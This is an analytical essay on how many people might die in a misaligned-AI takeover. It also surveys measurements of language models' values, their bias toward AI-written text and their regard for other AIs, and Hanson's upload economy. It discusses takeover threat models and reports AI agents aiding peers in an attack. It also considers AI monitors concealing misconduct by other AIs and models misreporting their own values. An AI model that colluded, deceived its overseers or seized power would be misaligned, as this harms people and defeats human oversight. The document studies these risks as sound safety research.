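Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how many people would die if misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that seriously violate their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. In that case, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people now living to die. He excludes takeovers in which uploads or other digital descendants of humans hold a substantial share of power, so the estimate has little bearing on a civilisation of uploads.

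He begins with deaths from industrial expansion, such as those caused by the AI boiling the oceans. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because somebody else would reward it for doing so. He then gives a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a short delay, or several systems might be in an industrial race in which none could slow down without falling behind. It might also never get round to saving people. Human organisations are usually bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, and an AI might be too.

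Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which Greenblatt rounds to a 70% chance that the AI is slightly motivated to spare people and that this is enough to save them. He raises this a little because he sees a 30% chance that the AI would care much more, enough to use over a thousandth of its resources on people, and because it might not want to expand quickly. The remaining risk from industry is in the first row below.

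| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the extinction cases; about 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not already caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
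| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so the expected death toll is about half of all people.

Most of the result depends on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. A commenter beneath the Redwood Research post accepts the structure of the argument but puts that chance at no more than 10–15%. If it were 15%, and slight motivation were enough in 85% of those cases, the chance that people survived industrial expansion would fall to about 13%, and the chance that a large share of them died would rise from 25% to 87%.

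John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. He expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Over all possible futures, with or without a takeover, he gives these chances:

- 63% that a superintelligence kills under 1% of people
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%
- 29% that it causes extinction or keeps only a tiny fraction of humans alive, in conditions like those of a zoo

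He does not show how he gets from these figures to 89%, but they match if every takeover kills more than 1% of people and those in the middle group kill half on average. Expected deaths are then 33% (29% plus 4%), and dividing by the 37% chance of takeover gives 89%. Takeovers that killed almost nobody would fall in the other 63% of futures, so leaving them out raises the average. If they made up another 10% of futures, the average would be about 70%.

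Levin doubts that a takeover would kill around half of humanity, for several reasons. People would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, so the AI would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He also compares a takeover to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Finally, he thinks a rogue AI might be irrational or malicious rather than a careful planner, in which case it would not be influenced by how little it would lose by sparing people.

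The last argument points to a real gap in Greenblatt's treatment, which mostly considers AI systems that act sensibly on their preferences. The airliner comparison is weaker, because wars and epidemics often kill an intermediate share of a population. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans. Levin would reply that a superintelligence could kill far more efficiently than a plague. But a superintelligence could also choose to stop.

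All these numbers are judgements, since no takeover has happened and there is no frequency to compare them with. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. He and Levin both say the difference between their estimates should not change what most people do, because even the lower one is terrible. The estimates are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting a death toll.

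### Shelters and uploads

A civilisation could keep people alive without preserving Earth. Greenblatt ranks preserving the planet as the option that would take the most resources, though probably less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters, while industry destroyed the environment outside, would take less. Keeping people only as uploads might take less still, around a trillionth or less. An AI willing to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive might therefore save everyone while letting the oceans boil.

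Shelters would need far less energy than the planet does. Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts. Even if growing their food took a hundred times as much, the total would be about 2 × 10^-13 of the Sun's output, or roughly one two-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Nearly all of that sunlight goes to oceans, deserts and wild plants, and an AI that valued only human bodies would see that as waste.

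Uploads might not use less energy than people in shelters. Current AI chips perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule. With the estimate from mouse neurons given earlier, one upload would use between 26 and 340 kilowatts on such chips, compared with about 10 kilowatts of light to grow one person's food. Uploads would use less energy only if the hardware were much better, or if the AI ran them slowly or stored them without running them. They would also suit an impatient civilisation, because it would not have to build new housing and farms before it wrecked the old ones. Greenblatt considers delay the AI's largest loss from keeping people alive.

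This ranking is bad news for people who refuse uploading. An AI that wanted human minds to continue, but did not care whether they ran on brains or computers, would have little reason to keep anyone in a body. It might let people choose between uploading and staying on a planet that was about to become uninhabitable. Many would choose uploading, but their consent would not mean much when the alternative was death.

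Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as death only if the person would still object on reflection. The AI would then have to judge what someone who refuses would think after more thought. Uploading them and asking would not settle this, because a person who believes the copy would be somebody else has no reason to accept the copy's answer. Greenblatt's definition also means that a future with no human bodies would not count as extinction if everyone had agreed to be uploaded. By his estimates, the chance that nobody remains biological is therefore at least 25% and could be considerably higher.

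The refusers would be in a worse position if most other people accepted. Fewer people need less shelter, but keeping Earth habitable takes as much sunlight for eighty million people as for eight billion. If an AI valued each biological human separately, the case for preserving the planet would weaken every time someone left. Those who stayed would be safer with an AI that valued Earth itself, or that treated their right to stay as independent of their number.

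### Reasons to spare humans without caring about them

Even an indifferent AI might spare humans because they could be useful later. Chakrabarti (2025) collects arguments of this kind in an open letter, and asks future AI systems to spare humanity out of self-interest. The letter updates one that James D. Miller and colleagues wrote in 2023.

One of its arguments is about option value, the advantage of keeping a choice open. A superintelligence will know more in a thousand years than it does now, and it may discover a reason to want humans that it can't yet foresee. Rebuilding human civilisation after destroying it could take more resources than leaving it alone. The argument is weaker because an AI could keep the option open without living humans, by storing people's genomes and brain scans along with a record of Earth's ecosystems. Chakrabarti asks a superintelligence that insists on destroying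 Earth to make sure that it could restore the planet, though an archive would do little for the people who had died.

Humans might also be worth keeping for scientific study. They are the only technological species known to have evolved, so studying them might help an AI understand others it met in space. But the research would need only a sample of people, and a researcher indifferent to its subjects would want to control their lives. The likely result is confinement for the people studied and neglect or death for most others.

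Distant civilisations could provide a stronger incentive to spare Earth. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who cared about what had happened to humans. They might refuse to cooperate with a system that had killed its creators, or offer it something in exchange for living humans. Because messages to its own distant branches would take years, the AI might also lose control of them and hope that they would follow a custom of sparing their creators. Chakrabarti adds that the AI might be inside a simulation built to test how it treated humans. In the earlier notation, each of these possibilities adds to *b*, the share of resources that the AI would expect to lose by destroying Earth. Because *c* is so small, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would make sparing Earth the better choice.

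Arguments from such tiny probabilities are weak because they can support almost anything. The aliens might reward an AI for removing a dangerous species, and a simulation might test whether the AI wastes resources. The incentives could cancel out unless the AI had evidence that one kind of observer was more common than the other.

Some writers go further and suggest trade between civilisations that can never communicate, known as acausal trade. Each side works out what the other would do in return for a favour, and acts on that prediction. For example, humans who had kept control of AI in one part of reality might help only those AI systems that would have spared humans elsewhere to achieve their goals. Greenblatt thinks only a tiny fraction of distant civilisations would have to offer such bargains, since sparing humans would take so few resources. He also notes that the AI would have to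 accept this kind of reasoning, which is not certain. Soares says one version of it has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it closely.

Alien buyers would have to want these particular humans. A commenter on the Redwood Research post points out that kind aliens might be just as pleased with a trillion other happy beings, which an AI could create anywhere. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, but the people could die in the meantime. To protect people living on Earth, the buyers would have to insist that both the population and the planet be kept alive, and the AI would have to expect that demand before meeting any buyers.

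## How present AI systems weigh people against AI

Ryan Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI in control of Earth would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and one of his critics gives no more than 15%. Neither figure comes from a measurement. Researchers have tried to measure something related in today's large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have asked the models to choose between outcomes for people and outcomes for AI, and observed how the models treat one another.

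### Turning choices into a scale of values

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between possible outcomes, two at a time. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models answered "A" or "B" to indicate which outcome they preferred. The researchers repeated each question with the options swapped, because the order can affect the answer.

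These answers show how often a model picks one outcome over another, but not how much it values each. To get a scale, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value a model gives an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average *μ*, with a spread *σ*. The chance that it picks *x* over *y* is then

*P* = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

where Φ is the standard bell curve's running total. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by one unit of the combined spread, it picks the better one 84% of the time. A program searches for the averages and spreads that best reproduce all the answers. This works only if the answers are fairly consistent. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have no scale at all, but in the largest models the chance of finding such a circle was below 1%.

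To compare people with AI systems, the researchers also asked about different quantities of the same thing, and fitted a curve to the value of *N* units:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Two quantities are worth the same to the model if their curves give the same value. If two things have the same slope *a*, one unit of the first is worth e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) units of the second. For well-being, the unit was the quality-adjusted life year, one year of life in full health.

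On this measure, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and Mazeika and colleagues call the model selfish. It also valued the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people, and one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

Even if the result is accurate, it is more worrying for the fair treatment of people than for their survival. A model that valued a human life year at a thousandth of its own would still give people some weight, and the argument that slight care would be enough requires no more than that. GPT-4o's answers are also mildly encouraging because they often fitted a curve on which each doubling of a quantity adds the same value. Slight care would remain effective as an AI grew richer if the AI valued its own resources in this way. But the questions were about numbers of lives and life years,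 and the model had no resources of its own to give up.

### Criticism of the exchange rates

The researchers described the options as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. Critics pointed out that an observation can imply other things. News that people in one country have recovered from a terminal illness may also suggest that the country has good hospitals, so a model could prefer that news without valuing those people's lives more. When one critic reworded the question, GPT-4o and its smaller version showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. When other researchers added a "neutral" answer, GPT-4o consistently valued human lives equally.

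One of the paper's authors replied that the models have no single scale of values that holds in every context. He also said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one. This weakens the alarming reading considerably, since a system making decisions about people's lives would probably reason first. The quick answers still matter, because an AI system could make many small decisions without much thought.

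Most of this criticism concerned comparisons between groups of people, but the comparison with AI has its own problems. A year of life in full health has no clear meaning for software, so GPT-4o's answers depended on how it interpreted the phrase. The formula can also turn a small difference into a large ratio. If the gap between *b*₁ and *b*₂ is 0.5 and the slope is 1, the exchange rate is 1.6 to one. If the slope is only 0.2, meaning that quantities have little effect on the model's choices, the same gap gives 12 to one.

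In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) ran the test on models current in October 2025, with almost all comparisons between groups of people. The results depended heavily on the measure. When asked about curing terminal illness, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, valued white people's lives far below those of other races. When asked about healthy life years, it valued white people about half as much as others, and when asked about deaths, it ranked Middle Easterners even lower than white people. That last result is less reliable because many answers to the questions about deaths were unusable.

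Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between people and AI on models released in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's follow-up, *AI Wellbeing*, instead examines whether models behave as though their own experiences can be good or bad. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the follow-up fits a scale of values to conversations instead of imagined states of the world. It found that models' reports about themselves agreed moderately with their choices between past conversations (average correlation 0.47 across 42 models). This agreement may indicate that models have something to weigh against human interests, but it doesn't show how they would weigh it.

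### Preferring what an AI wrote

AI assistants already make choices that affect people's incomes, such as which product to recommend. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the author of a description influences these choices. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. Each model then had to recommend one of two items, one described by a human and the other by an AI. They showed every pair in both orders.

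The AI descriptions might be better than the human ones, so the researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who wrote each description. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the AI description.

| Item | Author of the AI description | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
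| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap for products is so large that better writing is unlikely to explain all of it, unless models detect qualities that people miss. The gaps for papers and films are smaller, and the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, with six judging each type of item. The models are also several generations old.

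Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from 21,828 individual choices and confirmed the main finding. He also tested whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points. The order of the two descriptions had a much larger effect, alone deciding about 40% of the items in the typical run that recorded it. The models therefore seem to share a taste for a certain kind of prose, with little sign that they recognise and favour their own.

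Models' preference for AI prose can reverse when they are told who the author is. In another experiment, 556 people and 13 AI models judged passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and versions written by GPT-4. Some passages were labelled with the wrong author. People favoured passages labelled as human by about 14 percentage points, and the models by 34.

In other tasks, models may favour their own work. The University of Maryland (2026) reports that three of its current and former doctoral students found that models used in hiring may favour résumés generated by the same model. An applicant who wrote her own could lose the job even if the system had no bias against humans in general. Laurito and colleagues expect that people might have to pay for AI writing help to avoid this disadvantage, and that an economy of autonomous AI agents could gradually push humans out.

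### How AI systems treat one another

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five recent models (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) for concern for other AI systems, which is very different from a preference for AI prose. They placed each model in seven realistic work settings with another AI that was in difficulty or might come to harm, and recorded what the model did.

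In one setting, the model managed a second AI whose code received insulting reviews. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted it in 43% of sessions on average, but no model filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10%. When the struggling AI was a colleague instead of a subordinate, they offered support in 14% of sessions. In another setting, the user asked the model to build experiments that would give other AI systems impossible tasks. Nobody asked for a way for the subject to leave, but Claude added one 29% of the time, GPT 18% and Gemini 2%.

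Claude showed the most concern overall, and GPT the least. Claude and Gemini were kinder to models of their own family, while Grok was less kind to other copies of Grok. Cassel and colleagues caution that the behaviour may not come from concern for another system's welfare, since a model might share computing time to help the larger project.

These experiments did not include people in need of help, so they do not show that any model would put AI systems before humans. They matter to biological humans mainly because many plans for controlling AI use one system to monitor another. A monitor that regards shutdown as harmful to the other AI has a reason to conceal that AI's misconduct. The experiments do not establish that concern for other AIs leads to collusion, and none of the models secretly sabotaged the research they were asked to do.

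AI agents have already helped one another do harm outside the laboratory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cassel and colleagues quote METR's finding that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some sacrificed their own scores to test techniques for the others. They may have cared about their peers or regarded the whole group as themselves. Either would be a problem for people relying on AI police to protect Earth from other digital minds.

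Claude also helped other AI systems more when helping took less away from its own work. If care for humans follows the same pattern, people would be safest when sparing them requires the least sacrifice, and in most danger during a race or a war.

### What training for care could achieve

Developers can try to make a system care about people before it becomes powerful, which would raise *w*, the share of its resources it would willingly give up for human survival. Their stated aims have often been closer to obedience. In 2023, OpenAI launched a project on controlling superintelligence, to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intentions. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model to be harmless by having it criticise and revise its own answers.

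Obedience would protect people only while someone gave the right orders and the system accepted them. In a digital civilisation, many orders would come from other digital minds. A system that cared about people would have a reason to protect them even if nobody told it to, but it might also disobey a human instruction that it thought would hurt them.

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose that people keep the final decision and use automated tools to find and correct bad values in the AI. Meanwhile, the AI would develop a sense of itself, learn to infer what others think and feel, and then learn to treat their interests as its own. They model this on the evolution of morality in mammals, whose care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. The training would have to start while people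 could still control the system, much as parents teach a child before it grows up.

The comparison with mammals is not very reassuring. Humans have the empathy that Zeng and colleagues want to build into AI, and gorillas still depend on what humans decide to do with their forests. Understanding others also helps a system deceive them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, so their proposal keeps outside oversight. But they also expect oversight to become harder as AI grows more capable, so people would eventually depend on the AI's empathy.

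Zeng and colleagues also propose that humans change. They think a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep conventional human values and would ask for rights of its own, so the two sides should work out shared values together. This might produce a fairer society, but it gives biological humans less security than a fixed rule. If the shared values can change, people who want to go on living as they do could lose their protection. Zeng and colleagues admit there is no guarantee that superintelligence would live in harmony with humans.

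Some evidence suggests that training can change what models say they value. Mazeika and colleagues used census data to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained a model to match its preferences. The model's political bias fell, even on questions outside the training. They also found that larger models placed less value on AI gaining power by force, though some capable models were exceptions, and that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. That opposition might help a model keep caring about people if developers instilled that care early, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

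### How anyone would know that it had worked

Asking an AI system whether it cares about people is not a reliable test, because a system that wanted people to trust it would say yes whether or not it cared. Even an honest answer may be unreliable, since *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that the values models report do not predict their later judgements. In the experiments on how AI systems treat one another, Claude usually did not mention the other model's identity when that model was also a Claude. It admitted favouring its own family in 10% of cases and denied it in 3%.

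Looking inside the network might help show whether a model's answers are sincere. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to read a model's preferences from its internal activity, and in large models these predicted its choices nearly as well as the fitted scale did. However, the programs learned from the model's own answers, so if those were insincere, the programs would have learned to predict insincere answers.

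Watching what a system does is better, particularly when helping a person means giving up something the system has been trained to pursue. Experimenters could give a model limited computing time, create a situation in which a person needs some of it, and compare what the model does for the person with what it does for another AI. They could then increase how much the model has to give up until it stops helping, which would give a rough measurement of *w* for that task. They would also have to hide the purpose of the test, because the models in Cassel and colleagues' study protected their subjects more often when the user described the work as research on AI welfare.

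Even a well-designed test of this kind would cover only situations that people could arrange and survive. A system that depends on humans for electricity and can be switched off has reasons to treat them well even if it doesn't care about them. Those reasons would disappear if it controlled the power stations. Giving it that much real control in a test would mean taking the risk the test was supposed to rule out.

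A digital civilisation would also consist of later systems, and other AI systems might train many of them on different data. Good results from present models would show that training for care is possible, but each new generation would need its own tests. Uploads would need a different approach, because nobody trains them from scratch. Whether they cared about biological humans would depend on whose brains people had chosen to copy and what then happened to the copies.

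## Hanson's economy of uploads

Robin Hanson's economic model predicts that people would not choose which brains to copy based on kindness to humans. Hanson (1994) argues in *If Uploads Come First* that lenders would favour capable people who were willing to work hard for very little. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes the resulting society in detail, including its cooling pipes. Biological humans lose their jobs in this society, but he hopes they could live comfortably on their investments.

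Hanson assumes that uploads arrive while AI is still far from matching human abilities, which now looks unlikely. Much of his model would also apply to AI systems, because the owner of any software that can do a person's job can copy it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as later saying that some kind of AI, perhaps uploads or something more alien, could make the world economy double every few months. But his argument about social ties depends on uploads, since AI systems have no human relatives.

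### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy already knows contract law and can start work at once, so a lender can advance the price of its hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs to live and repay the loan, it makes sense to create another, and each new copy pushes fees down. Copying stops when fees reach the lowest income that any capable upload will accept. There are now more lawyers, but most of the original ones have lost their work, perhaps to copies of a single person.

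Hanson expects that by the time about a thousand people have been scanned, nearly all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of renting an upload's hardware and utilities. Suppose a contract takes a human lawyer a day, and an upload can do the same work with 50 cents' worth of hardware and utilities. The fee would then fall to $2 at most, so the human lawyer could still sell her work but could not live on the income.

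That result requires much better computers than today's. On the figures given earlier, an upload running at human speed on current chips would use 26 to 340 kilowatts. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity alone would cost $31 to $408 a day, which is more than most people live on. Lawyers in rich countries would therefore be at risk of losing their jobs to uploads well before farm workers in poor ones. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

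Competition would change what uploads want as well as what they earn. Hanson expects the most successful lineages to be those that earn the highest long-term return, spend it on new copies and skills, and cut anything that does not make them more productive. Looking after biological humans would be one such expense. Competition would therefore push *w*, the share that uploads willingly give up for human survival, towards zero. Humans would then have to rely on *b*, the share that uploads would lose by harming them.

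### How fast the economy would grow

Low wages do not make the whole economy poor, because the work still gets done and the owners of capital keep much of the gain. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that an upload economy might double every month, rather than about every 15 years as now, because factories could produce an upload's hardware as quickly as any other machine.

Hanson gives two arguments for a doubling time of a month. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need five weeks. He also notes that growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month.

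Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, rejects both arguments in his review of the book on the economics website Econlib. He argues that real factories need planning permission, raw materials and sites, and that any task uploads did badly would have to wait for humans. In a later Econlib post he puts the chance of monthly doubling, even if uploads exist, at no more than one in a million. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have dismissed the earlier jumps in the same way. That is a fair objection to odds as low as one in a million, but it doesn't make monthly doubling likely, because a printer that has copied itself still needs metal and a power station.

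### Two people in the upload economy

Suppose a bookkeeper rents a flat and has no savings, while her neighbour does the same job but has $50,000 in a fund of company shares. If Hanson is right that the economy would double every month, and the fund doubles only every two months because uploads and new firms keep part of the gain, the neighbour's position would change as follows.

| Months after the boom begins | Size of the economy | Value of the fund | Neighbour's share of the economy |
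|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50,000 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 times larger | $400,000 | 1/8 of what it was |
| 12 | 4,096 times larger | $3.2 million | 1/64 of what it was |

Both lose their jobs early on. The neighbour becomes rich, although her share of the world's wealth shrinks. Hanson expects the same for humans as a group, with their total wealth rising fast while their share falls.

How well she lives depends on prices. Anything whose cost is mostly labour becomes cheap, including legal advice, software and most manufactured goods. Food probably becomes cheaper too at first, because in rich countries most of its shop price pays for processing, transport and selling. The price of electricity stays near the cost of building new power plants, which robots can build cheaply while there are still sites for them. Land near the upload cities becomes expensive almost immediately, but land elsewhere may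 not.

If uploads begin to want the countryside, these prices would rise instead. Nobody can make more land, so rents could rise as fast as the economy. At that rate, rents would rise 4,096-fold over the year in the table while the neighbour's fund grew 64-fold, so she could afford only 1/64 as much land as before. Food prices would also rise, since crops need land and sunlight, and farmers could not increase production in the month it took prices to double. She would be safer if her fund also owned farmland and power stations.

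The bookkeeper is in trouble much sooner. She has no income to buy even cheap bread, and her next rent payment is due in weeks. Before the boom she could have exchanged part of her future wages for shares, as Hanson recommends, but nobody will buy a claim on her wages now. She depends on relatives, charity or the state. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* interprets the book as saying that humans without investments die out.

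If rents stayed under control, she would need very little capital to avoid eviction and live in comfort. A fund that doubles every two months grows by 41% a month, so with about $4,800 she could spend $2,000 a month without reducing the fund.

### Whether uploads would leave the countryside alone

Hanson's uploads crowd into a few very dense cities. A mind running at a thousand times human speed notices even short delays, so it has to be within about 15 kilometres of others to meet them comfortably. Cooling pipes and transport take up about half of each city's volume. As Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* explains, the cities would be too hot for people, and space there would be too valuable to give to them. Humans live far away, on land that uploads have little reason to visit.

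This arrangement might seem stable because an upload could need so little space and power. In 1994 Hanson described an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall that used 16 watts and ran about 260 times faster than a person. He said billions could live in a single high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. Eight billion of them would need 128 gigawatts. Solar farms averaging 20 watts per square metre could supply that from 6,400 square kilometres, an area equal to 0.04% of the world's cropland.

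But the number of uploads would not stay at eight billion. If it doubled every month and each upload kept using the same power, after a little over eleven months they would need solar farms as large as all the world's cropland. Building in deserts first would delay this by a month or two, and a tenfold improvement in efficiency would delay it by just over three. Hanson expects efficient hardware, but efficiency has physical limits and the population would keep doubling. Waste heat would become dangerous sooner, after about nine monthly doublings of today's energy use.

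A commenter on Hanson's reply to Caplan estimates that if production started at today's tonnage of cement and doubled every month, it would yield enough material for a Dyson swarm in about two years. He assumes solar cells a thousandth of a millimetre thick and ignores most of the difficulties of mining and launching the material. Still, people could count on keeping the countryside for only about a year at Hanson's growth rate, based on the farmland calculation alone. They would have longer if growth were much slower, as Caplan expects.

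### Why uploads might respect human property

Humans own everything at the start, including the land and the companies that make uploads. Hanson hopes they would live like retirees in the new economy. Younger people today could take retired people's houses by force, but they don't, partly because this would threaten the legal and financial system that protects their own property, and partly because they know and love many retired people. Uploads would have the same reasons to leave humans alone if both groups used the same courts, banks and stock exchanges. Hanson's uploads also retire, running slowly and cheaply on their savings, so a rule that let others seize retirees' wealth would threaten them too.

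In 1994, Hanson joked that short people don't kill all the tall people in the night because they would have to worry that blond people were next, and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property. He relies more on shared law than on shared values.

Height is a poor comparison, though, because it varies gradually, while the line between a human body and a computer is very clear. Governments have often taken property from one identifiable group without making everyone else's insecure. In 1942 the United States confined about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, many of whom lost homes and businesses. Uploads might likewise write a law that took property only from biological owners, which would frighten their own retirees less than general looting would.

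Uploads would also have few social ties to biological humans. Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of about a thousand people. If each donor had fifty close friends and relatives, only 50,000 of the world's eight billion people would have a personal connection to the uploads who did most of the work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that scanning a human brain will always be a large physical undertaking, and Hanson thinks expensive scans would favour the first few donors even more. Copies would remember their families, but a copy running a thousand times faster than a human would experience a relative's sentence as lasting over an hour.

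However, uploads would gain less and less from seizing human property. At first humans own nearly everything, so the share *c* that uploads forgo by respecting human property is very large. If human wealth grew like the neighbour's fund, *c* would be under 2% after a year, and even a modest risk to everyone else's property would make seizure not worthwhile. Uploads would be most tempted early on, when they still remembered human life well and depended on humans for many things. The argument fails if uploads could take human wealth without making other owners fear for their own property. According to Scientific American, such clever minds would find a way to take all of the humans' income, leaving people to live on welfare or die out.

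### Caplan's calculation

Caplan's main objection is that a small risk adds up quickly when minds run fast. Suppose each generation of uploads has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans. If the generations' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* generations does it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

Caplan gives about 40% per calendar year, a figure that corresponds to 100 generations per year. Hanson's typical upload runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences a thousand years in a calendar year, or 40 generations of 25 years. With 40 generations, the formula gives 18% per calendar year.

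The 25-year generation is based on human childbearing, which uploads do not need. If uploads replaced one another only after century-long careers, there would be ten generations a year and the risk would be 5%. But the era might last longer than Hanson says. If it still took twelve doublings, but each lasted a year, there would be 480 generations of 25 years and a 91% risk. Caplan thinks the economy will never double even that fast. If he is right, the era would last even longer and his worry about expropriation would be more serious, unless slower growth also meant that uploads thought more slowly.

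The risks in different generations might also not be independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that upload society is the kind that seizes property, in which case the risk is 2.5% in each generation, and an 80% chance that the risk is zero. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but each peaceful generation is evidence that the society is safe, and the total risk can never exceed 20%. Alternatively, the risk might grow as uploads forget their human origins. Caplan expects this because he thinks uploads would develop a separate identity within a few of their generations. In a summary on Econlib, he adds that they would vastly outnumber rich humans who no longer contributed anything. The table compares the three assumptions.

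| Assumption | Risk over 40 generations | Risk over 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 0.5% per generation | 18% | 39% |
| One in five chance of a society with a 2.5% risk per generation, otherwise none | 13% | 18% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% and doubles every 20 generations | 26% | 96% |

Caplan offers no evidence for the 0.5% figure, but it is hardly pessimistic. It means one expropriation every 5,000 years on average, and human societies have seized property much more often than that. France took the Church's land in 1789, and Russia took its landowners' estates in 1917. With 40 generations per calendar year, keeping the risk under 1% per calendar year would require uploads to go about 100,000 subjective years on average between seizures of human property, more than ten times as long as any legal system has lasted.

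The calculation treats subjective time as the only thing that matters. Uploads could debate expropriation a thousand times faster than people, but seizing a mine or a farm would still require machines to travel there. Humans could also be expropriated without being killed. Caplan moves from expropriation to extinction when he concludes that humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the era. Even expropriation has only a 40% chance by his own figures.

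Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as more reassuring than he was. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" was not the same as "don't worry", and that he could offer few guarantees. He said the whole upload era might last only a year or two, and he could say little about what would happen to humans after that. Caplan asked again whether the calculation was wrong, and if so, why. Hanson's reply had not disputed the arithmetic, and he probably could not have done so without explaining why the risk per generation would be far below 0.5%.

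A future of a year or two is short for a person who hopes to live another forty, but Hanson seems less troubled by this than most people would be. According to Econlib (2016), he scored a future in which civilisation reaches the upload era 5, and one in which biological humans die out a year later 4.9.

Caplan does not fear uploads because he thinks employers would copy the most docile workers they could find, who would never rebel. Hanson thinks such extreme docility is implausible, because the most productive people today are not especially meek. Even if Caplan is right, whoever gives the uploads orders could still threaten humans.

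### Stolen computers

In an upload economy, both human property and the uploads themselves would consist largely of records on computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that safety depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Uploading looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but uploads are more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

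In an upload economy, a group that stole a data centre able to run a million uploads could fill it with copies of its most loyal member, who could immediately start working on the next theft. If such attacks usually succeeded, both humans and uploads would have a reason to strike first. Hanson's shared courts would not help much, because they could not enforce a judgment against thieves who also controlled the bank's computers.

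Uploads would fear theft too. Hanson writes that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. Ordinary uploads would therefore have a strong interest in secure computers, and the same protections could secure the records of which humans own shares. An advanced AI might defeat these protections. A commenter in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum thread about the paper, says that a capable non-human AI would probably find uploads easy to hack or enslave.

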